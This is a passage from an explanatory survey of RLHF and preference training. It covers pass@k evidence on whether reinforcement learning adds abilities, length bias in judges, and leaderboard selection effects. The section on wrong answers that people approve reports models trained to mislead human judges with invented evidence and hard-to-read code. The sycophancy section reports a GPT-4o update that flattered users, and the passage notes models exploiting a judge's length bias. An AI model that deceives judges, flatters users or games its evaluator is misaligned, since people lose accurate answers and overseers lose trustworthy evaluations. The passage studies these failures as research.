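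These results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning only teaches style, but they don't show that the reasoning was new. Raghavendra and colleagues scored one answer per question and gave the base models no worked examples in the prompt. The curve would rise in the same way if training took a model from solving a problem in one of ten attempts to solving it in nine.

Their experiment with news is better evidence that training can add something the base model lacked. They wrote questions about 100 events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ends, then fine-tuned models on the events. Some questions needed a second step, such as naming the father of the artist with the most-streamed song of the year. On these, the base model's score rose from 12% to 37%, and the score of a version already fine-tuned to reason in steps rose from 27% to 55%.

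The team concluded that training a model to reason first helps it absorb new facts. The evidence for this is weak for fine-tuning, since fine-tuning on the news added 28 points to one model's score and 25 to the other's, on a test of only 100 questions. It is much stronger for facts supplied in the prompt, which added 44 points to the reasoning model's score and 22 to the base model's. Some answers also seem to have been easy to guess, since the reasoning model scored 27% before it had seen any of the news.

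If preference training teaches a model a new fact, such as who recorded a song, that fact has to come from the text of one of the answers, because the labeller's choice only records which answer they preferred.

### How two weak answers can teach a better one

The training answers don't have to be better than the model's own, as Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. In their simplest experiment, an answer counted as better if it had more bold headings. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which already wrote about six headings per answer, on answers with two or three.

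| Training | Average number of bold headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| Prefer answers with 3 to answers with 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer answers with 2 to answers with 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer some answers with 3 to others with 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation training reduced the model's number of headings towards three. Training on the comparisons pushed it towards more headings with no upper limit, and it ended up turning nearly every word into one. DPO's loss depends on the difference between the two answers, so whatever they have in common largely cancels out, including their shortage of headings in this case.

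The team then tried this on general ability, starting from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. They paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, and always labelled the larger model's answer as the winner. No person judged the answers, though GPT-4o agreed with the labels about 80% of the time. DPO on these pairs raised Tülu's average to 63.4. The official Tülu 3 preference data, which used much stronger models and GPT-4o as a judge, raised it to 63.0.

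That average overstates how weak the teachers were. The larger Qwen model scored 63.1 on MATH, about twice Tülu's 31.2, so Tülu may have learned some maths by imitating it. A clearer test used pairs written by the 1.5-billion-parameter model and an even smaller one, which scored 66.2 and 39.2 on GSM8K. Training on their answers still raised Tülu's score from 76.0 to 79.8.

Geng and colleagues explain how this can work with a simple classifier that sorts points into two groups. Each classifier corresponds to a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the true one:

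accuracy = 1 − angle/180°

A student with 80% accuracy is 36° off. Suppose it has two teachers, one 70% accurate (54° off) and one 60% accurate (72° off). Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it, on average, along the difference between the teachers' directions. If each direction has length one, the part of that difference that points towards the truth is

cos 54° − cos 72° = 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28

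This is positive whenever the preferred teacher is more accurate, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The difference also contains the teachers' errors, but in a space with many dimensions, those errors are usually nearly perpendicular to the student's own, so a short step in that direction does little harm. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with these accuracies can improve the student.

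The improvement can be tiny. If all three models' errors are at right angles to one another, the student reaches 80.2% accuracy when training stops at the best point. If the two teachers' errors point the same way, most of those errors cancel, and the student can reach 87.4%. Pairs written by two models from the same family would therefore work better, since those models probably share many mistakes.

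Tülu got worse when trained on some pairs, including those where the preferred answer came from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both kinds of answer became less likely during training, and the team suspect that Tülu was unlearning good qualities that both kinds shared.

Tülu's answers on GSM8K became better than the ones it learned from, so plain imitation can't explain the improvement. But the model could already solve three-quarters of the problems, and the team didn't check whether it had been unable to solve the additional ones before training or had solved them only some of the time.

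### Counting solvable problems

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards allows a sharper test of whether training adds abilities, because a program can check hundreds of attempts at each problem. The rewards come from these checks rather than from human preferences, so the results show what reinforcement learning can do when the reward is nearly always correct.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. For maths, they started from base models with no supervised fine-tuning and gave both versions the same prompt without worked examples. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts.

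The next table tracks Qwen2.5 7B through one training run on 2,000 competition problems. Scores are the percentage of problems the model solved at least once.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Unseen problems, 1 attempt | Unseen problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
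| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After training, the model solved more than four times as many of the training problems in one attempt as it had before, but about 43 fewer of the 821 unseen problems when given 256 attempts. After step 150, its one-attempt score rose by 16 points on the training problems and only 3 on the unseen ones. It was increasingly fitting the 2,000 training problems, which may explain part of the later drop in its 256-attempt score.

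On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the base version of Qwen2.5 7B solved 23 at least once. A version trained on other maths problems solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. To account for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues removed 12 problems that the model could sometimes answer without working, and found the same pattern. They also read the solutions that reached the right answer on the hardest remaining problems. Leaving out one unclear case, they found valid working for five of the six that the base model had solved.

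Lucky guesses are less likely to succeed in programming, because a solution has to pass many tests. On a stretch of about 50 problems, a model trained with verifiable rewards solved 20 and its starting model solved 23. One of the 20 was a problem the starting model hadn't solved. That could be a new ability or chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row 28% of the time.

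By contrast, a Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. DPO on a stronger model's answers might also expand the range of problems a model can solve.

### Longer runs and easier steps

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result. Liu and others claim in their 2025 project, ProRL, that prolonged reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve, according to a summary by Chen, Gao and Wu in *CoScale-RL* (2026). The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues, at least for training that follows a curriculum, a planned order of tasks that usually runs from easy to hard.

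Arithmetic shows why the order could matter. In the ten-step problem from the previous section, the base model gets each step right a third of the time, so it solves the whole problem once in 59,000 attempts. In 256 attempts it would almost certainly fail every time, leaving nothing to reward. Training can begin with two-step problems, which the model would solve one time in nine. If practice on short problems makes each step 90% reliable, and that reliability carries over to longer problems, the model will solve the ten-step problem 35% of the time. By the test at the start of this section, that is a new ability, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time.

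This helps reconcile the two sides. Reinforcement learning that only rewards complete solutions to hard problems will mostly reinforce what the model can already do. If training first makes the model reliable at the parts of a problem, the model can learn to combine them in ways that nobody would have found by sampling the base model.

When a model rarely solves a problem, Chen and colleagues first train it on supplied solutions. They estimate that a model with a 0.1% success rate may need 10,000 or more attempts at a problem to get a stable update. They therefore fine-tuned a weak 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on several solutions to each problem, many of them written by a stronger model, and started reinforcement learning on a problem once the model's success rate reached 5%. On 200 counting and probability problems, the original model scored 2.6%. Reinforcement learning alone raised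 this to 3.5%, supervised fine-tuning on several solutions to 4.3%, and their full method, which repeats the two stages, to 14.2%.

They describe this as breaking the model's ability boundary. The 14.2% is a score for single attempts, so the original model might have been able to solve the same problems with more tries. Any new ability may also have come from the stronger model's solutions, as it did with DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

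### After four billion tokens

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities a model gained in pretraining, it should fail on a model that has had very little pretraining. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* tests this prediction. The Harvard team pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to each copy.

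The checkpoint saved after 4 billion tokens of pretraining solved about 2% of GSM8K problems with one attempt at each, even with eight worked examples in its prompt. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 18% without any examples. For checkpoints with at least 10 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning on one solution per problem.

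Four billion tokens is only about a fifth of what a common rule of thumb recommends for a model of this size. But about 20% of the pretraining text was high-quality maths, so the model was probably trained on some 800 million tokens of it. The later training set had about 80,000 problems, so a full run of ten passes, with 32 attempts at each problem per pass, would involve about 26 million attempts.

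The early results also depended on luck. Some runs starting from copies trained on 4 to 10 billion tokens barely improved, and the team report the runs that did improve. Two runs from the same 4-billion-token copy had nearly identical training rewards, yet one improved a lot on GSM8K, while the other hardly improved when given one attempt per problem and got worse when given 32.

On the harder problems in MATH, reinforcement learning alone did worse than the usual pipeline at every stage of pretraining. Making the model four times larger raised its starting score but not the gain from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly maths text to pretraining increased that gain substantially. So the amount of pretraining that reinforcement learning needs depends on the task, and relevant text seems to matter more than the total amount of text.

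The Harvard team argue that narrowing comes from doing supervised fine-tuning first. In their experiments, reinforcement learning slightly reduced the 32-attempt score when it followed supervised fine-tuning, and raised it when it started from the pretrained model. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' maths models also skipped supervised fine-tuning and still scored below their base models. The number of attempts may account for some of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues often saw the base model overtake the trained one only after tens or hundreds of attempts, and the Harvard team stopped at 32. The Qwen models had also had far more pretraining, which left less for reinforcement learning to add.

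More varied examples also helped. Supervised fine-tuning alone, with about 23 correct solutions per problem, beat reinforcement learning when models had 8 or 32 attempts. A good set of solutions can show a model approaches that its own attempts may miss.

### What carries over to comparisons

Like training on verifiable rewards, training on comparisons works only if the policy sometimes produces a better answer and the judge recognises it. Comparisons make the first condition easier to meet. If all sixteen of the policy's attempts at a problem fail, a checker that only looks at the final answer gives them the same score, but a person can still say which attempt came closest.

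If a labeller in the ten-step problem prefers whichever attempt gets further before its first mistake, half of all random pairs will contain one attempt that gets further than the other. Training can therefore use these comparisons from the start, even though only one attempt in 59,000 succeeds. Christiano and colleagues' labellers similarly rewarded progress in the driving game Enduro. Geng and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Yao and others in which models improved at knowledge puzzles and writing biographies after training on pairs of wrong answers, one less wrong than the other.

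Comparisons make the judge's job harder. To reward progress on the ten-step problem, the judge has to find the first mistake, which may take as much skill as solving the problem. A judge who can't do this has to rely on something else, such as how clear or confident the answer looks. When Raghavendra and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare two models' answers to GSM8K problems, 84% of the time it preferred the model trained on LIMA's examples, although that model was right less than a third as often as the one trained on maths. Training on those preferences would probably have made a model worse at maths.

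Long training runs make judging answers even harder, because a reward model, unlike a program's tests, becomes less reliable as the policy changes. If adding an ability takes thousands of steps on increasingly hard problems, as the case for longer training implies, labellers will have to keep judging new answers during training.

Preference comparisons can add an ability under the right conditions. Christiano and colleagues used them to teach a simulated robot to backflip. The robot could easily practise many times, the researchers could see which of two clips was closer to a flip, and they kept giving feedback as it improved. It is still unproven that comparisons can add abilities to language models. Geng and colleagues come closest to showing this, but confirming that their comparisons taught Tülu something new would require sampling the SFT model thousands of times on the problems Tülu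 solved after preference training.

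## How much of the gain comes from the way it is measured?

Preference training teaches a model to win comparisons, and most studies then score the model by how many it wins. Anything that appeals to judges without improving the answers can therefore raise the score in both training and testing. In an extreme case, GPT-4o judged 84% of comparisons in favour of the model that was much worse at maths.

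The overlap between training and measurement is harmless when approval is the goal. Ziegler and colleagues wanted GPT-2 to write text that readers find happy, so readers' opinions were the right test. People are also the best judges of whether a reply to someone panicking about a presentation is comforting. But they can only guess from the reply whether one practice run will rescue the talk, so their approval is not a reliable test of that advice.

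When answers are right or wrong, approval stands in for correctness. Let c be the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers that judges approve, and b the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × b

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and judges approve 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is 60%. If training raises the share of right answers to 75%, approval rises to 70%. It also rises to 70% if the share of right answers stays the same but the wrong ones become convincing enough for judges to approve 60% of them. The approval rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the model's answers became more accurate or just more convincing.

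Testing with different people only partly solves the problem. InstructGPT did about equally well with labellers who hadn't helped to train it, but both groups could be swayed by a confident tone. Training labels and test scores can also come from the same or related AI models. GPT-4o labelled preference data for Tülu 3, and a related model, GPT-4 Turbo, judges AlpacaEval, the test on which Tülu 3 made much of its gain. In Asghari and colleagues' experiments, the same reward model simulated the training labels and graded the results.

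### Longer answers

Stiennon and colleagues found that length explained about a third of their model's lead over supervised fine-tuning. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues found that it could explain much more. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models, now long obsolete, on three preference datasets, then grouped answers of similar length from before and after reinforcement learning. The average gain within these groups estimates how much of the extra reward came from something other than length.

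| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Average tokens, before and after | Reward gain not explained by length | Win rate over SFT | Win rate with a length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | human labellers | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical questions) | forum votes | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (conversations) | a model prompted to write good and bad answers | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

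The 2% for WebGPT is unreliable because few answers written before training were as long as those written after it. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the figure was 15%. The Stack answers were already near the maximum length, so training had less room to lengthen them.

The last column shows results for models trained with a formula instead of a reward model. The formula measured only how close an answer came to a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. AI judges meant to imitate human annotators rated these models about as highly as those trained with reward models.

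Length can't be the whole explanation, though. When the team sampled eight WebGPT answers from the SFT model and kept the longest, the answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. The model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens but won 56%. The team suspect that the KL penalty stopped the trained model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to add description instead. Without the penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

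Longer answers can also be better because they contain more useful information. The *RLHF Book* gives two example answers to a question about sleeping better. The short one recommends a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a quiet, dark bedroom. The long one has headings and lists, and it also suggests morning light, getting up for a while if sleep won't come, and seeing a clinician if the problem lasts. If people prefer the long answer, their choice doesn't show whether they liked the extra advice or the layout.

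The WebGPT reward model seems to have relied mostly on answer length. It picked the answer people preferred 61.5% of the time, but only 52.6% after the team balanced its training data for length, barely better than chance. Another intervention cut the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to 0.35 without reducing accuracy, so a reward model doesn't have to depend this heavily on length.

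### Correcting a win rate for length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as its opponent's. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. The team fit a logistic regression to these verdicts:

log-odds of winning = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term

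The model term measures general quality relative to the opponent, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The coefficient φ measures how much length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off at 1, so once an answer is much longer than its opponent's, making it longer still earns little extra credit. To correct the win rate, the team set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted chance of winning over all instructions.

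Suppose a model is as good as its opponent, its answers are one standard deviation longer, and φ is 1. The length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, so the model wins 68% of the time instead of the 50% it would win without that term.

Correcting for length makes the test much harder to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when the prompt asked for concise answers and 64.3% when it asked for as much detail as possible. The corrected rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places in the corrected ranking, as expected if they had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

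The corrected ranking also agreed better with the public's ranking on Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). If the increase is real, GPT-4 Turbo favors long answers more than the public does.

Correcting for length can also remove real improvements. If training teaches a model to include useful steps that it used to leave out, its answers become longer and better, and holding length fixed removes some of the measured gain. The correction doesn't adjust for other features that appeal to judges, such as headings, bold text and a friendly tone. Chatbot Arena's style control applies a similar regression to human votes, with terms for formatting as well as length. Tülu 3's gain on AlpacaEval was already corrected for length, so longer answers are unlikely to be the main cause, but layout and tone could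 still be.

### Choosing what to show the leaderboard

Companies advertise their Arena scores, which gives them a reason to optimise for Arena in particular. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of about two million Arena comparisons, found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. It counted 27 private models from Meta shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

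Submitting several models and publishing only the best score is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models, and part of the gain is luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with margins of error of about 20 points. Four other models ranked between them. If those margins are 95% intervals, picking the highest score from 27 identical copies would add about 22 points on average. That is enough to pass several rivals, but a model with a 22-point lead over another would win only 53% of the votes between them.

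Real versions of a model differ, so choosing among them can raise the score more. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. Some of that gap may exist because voters do prefer the second version. But a company that tests many versions and publishes the highest-scoring one will appear to have a better training method than a company that trains equally good models and submits its first. The team also simulated the effect but reported conflicting figures, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

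Companies whose models appear more often also collect more of the public's prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. These prompts help predict later ones, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on different amounts of the data to measure how much it could help. Arena Hard uses difficult prompts from Arena, and here GPT-4o judged the model's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

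| Share of training data from Arena | Arena Hard win rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena. MMLU is a weak test of that conclusion because fine-tuning can improve a model in other ways without changing its exam scores much. RLHF, for example, had little effect on GPT-4's exam scores. Open-ended prompts from another source would be a fairer test. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, so it shows how much familiar data can raise a win rate, whatever the training method.

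Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena. They asked the organisers about unequal treatment in November 2024, and the next month the organisers published a policy committing them to show models at a consistent rate. In early 2025, the team still found that a single OpenAI or Google model could appear in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the figure for Reka, a start-up, never exceeded 3.3%. They recommended that Arena publish every score and limit each company to about three private versions at a time.

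### Wrong answers that people approve

Researchers have to measure both approval and correctness to find out whether one can change without the other. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this for two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of similar size wrote programs.

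The team trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a general reward model based on Arena votes and one with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the team rewarded the model when a program passed its two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked code in a pilot study. The programming experiment therefore didn't train on comparisons.

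The team then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes and the full passage for each answer, and ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model had produced each output.

| Setup | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
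|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. With the task-specific reward model, the judges did worse than chance. They spent at least as long on the trained models' output, so reduced effort doesn't explain their errors. The question-answering model had learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so the students relied on a few simple tests, which faulty programs often passed. When the team rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and people accepted wrong outputs much less often.

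*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) traces much of that paper's result to faults in its training code. The code cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, this made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models never saw the passages. The model therefore had almost no way to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. In a rerun of the original setup, it gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

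Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages and switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering. Training with a general reward model now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but cut the passages again, accuracy hardly rose above chance. Human preferences can therefore teach a model to give correct answers if the reward model has enough information to recognise them.

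The critics reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. Many programming problems were also cut short, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. Members of Wen's team argue, in a reply included in another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that withholding the passage was realistic because labellers often lack time to check long sources. That may be true of some labelling work, but the 2024 paper presented its setup as standard practice without mentioning the missing text. Its results are good evidence of what can happen when the training judge can't check an answer, but only weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary RLHF.

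### Sycophancy

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

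Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which favoured a model trained to earn a thumbs-up. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it followed the users' ratings and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add such a test. Because the update combined several changes, nobody can say how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

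Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimising a reward will make a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user says something false, and the reference policy agrees with probability p. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees scores g points more than every answer that corrects the user. The reweighting formula then gives a new probability of agreeing:

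p × exp(g/β) / (p × exp(g/β) + 1 − p)

If the reward gap is one point and β is 1, a model that agrees 20% of the time before training will agree 40% of the time afterward, while one that agrees 1% of the time will rise to just under 3%. A moderate bias in the reward therefore does the most damage on claims the model was already unsure about.

In practice, scores vary among agreeing answers and among corrections. Under light training, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have the higher average score. Under heavier training, the highest scores count for more, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make sycophancy rise even if corrections score better on average. A test early in training could miss this rise. In the team's experiments, reward gaps were common and predicted which way behaviour would shift.

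The bias in the reward can come from labellers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises a finding by Sharma and others that people are more likely to prefer answers that match a user's views. If the people who test a model have the same tendency, they will count its increased agreement with users as an improvement.

### Judges without firm opinions

Random errors by judges make gains look smaller. If judges choose at random in 30% of comparisons, a true win rate of 85% is measured as 74.5%. Only errors that favour one kind of answer can inflate a gain.

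Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many errors are biased in one direction. People often give opinions on questions they have never thought about, and the wording or setting can influence their answers. The team found such a bias among inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

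In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. This suggests that few people held their preferences firmly, though their original choices weren't necessarily random, because people can forget a weak but real preference. Wu also found that corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels used to train reward models halved the reward signal but hardly changed the models' accuracy at predicting preferences. Good accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned what its developers wanted.

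### Telling real gains from apparent ones

Researchers can estimate how much of a gain comes from measurement by changing how they test the model. The next table lists the result each check would give if a single explanation accounted for the whole gain. "Earlier model" means the model before preference training.

| Check | Elicitation | New ability | Narrowing | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
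| Use a judge with different weaknesses | gain remains | gain remains | gain remains for single answers | gain shrinks or disappears |
| Compare answers of equal length | gain remains, except any part due to useful detail | gain remains, except any part due to useful detail | gain mostly remains | gain shrinks if judges were rewarding length |
| Use tasks unlike the training prompts | gain appears where the earlier model had unused ability | gain appears where the new skill is useful | gain may become a loss where rare approaches are needed | gain from familiar prompts disappears, but gain from style may remain |
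| Check answers against facts | accuracy rises to a level the earlier model could reach in several attempts | model solves problems that the earlier model failed in many attempts | accuracy rises for one attempt but not for many | approval rises but accuracy doesn't |

A new judge helps only if its weaknesses differ from those of the judge used in training. Replacing one hurried labeller with another, or GPT-4o with GPT-4 Turbo, may change little. Groups of three to five people with no time limit determined the correct answers to Wen and colleagues' questions, and they could catch errors that a judge with only three minutes would miss.

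To match lengths fairly, researchers should compare answers to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues grouped answers of similar length across different prompts, so a long answer from the model before training may have come from a question that needed a long answer. Researchers could instead sample many answers to each prompt from both models and pair those closest in length. If length is the only bias, the true gain should lie between the ordinary win rate and the length-matched one, because part of the preference for longer answers is deserved.

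Testing on unfamiliar tasks can reveal that a model has learned the habits of one test, but it can miss a bias in the judge. In Kirk and colleagues' tests, models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar prompts better than models trained with SFT. But a model that has learned to write long, confident answers will also write them for new prompts, and a judge who likes such answers will still reward them.

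Checking facts avoids relying on the judge's taste, but it can miss other faults. Ziegler and colleagues' summaries became more accurate, but mostly because the model was copying. When an answer has no facts to check immediately, researchers could still follow what happens next. They could randomly assign the two replies to different nervous presenters and have an audience rate the talks without knowing which reply each presenter had read.

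Where automatic checks exist, they show that some of the gain from preference training is real. For example, Olmo 3 Think improved on LiveCodeBench, where programs have to pass tests and a pleasant style doesn't raise the score. The gain for the 405-billion-parameter Tülu 3 is less certain, because nearly all of it came from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo is the only judge.
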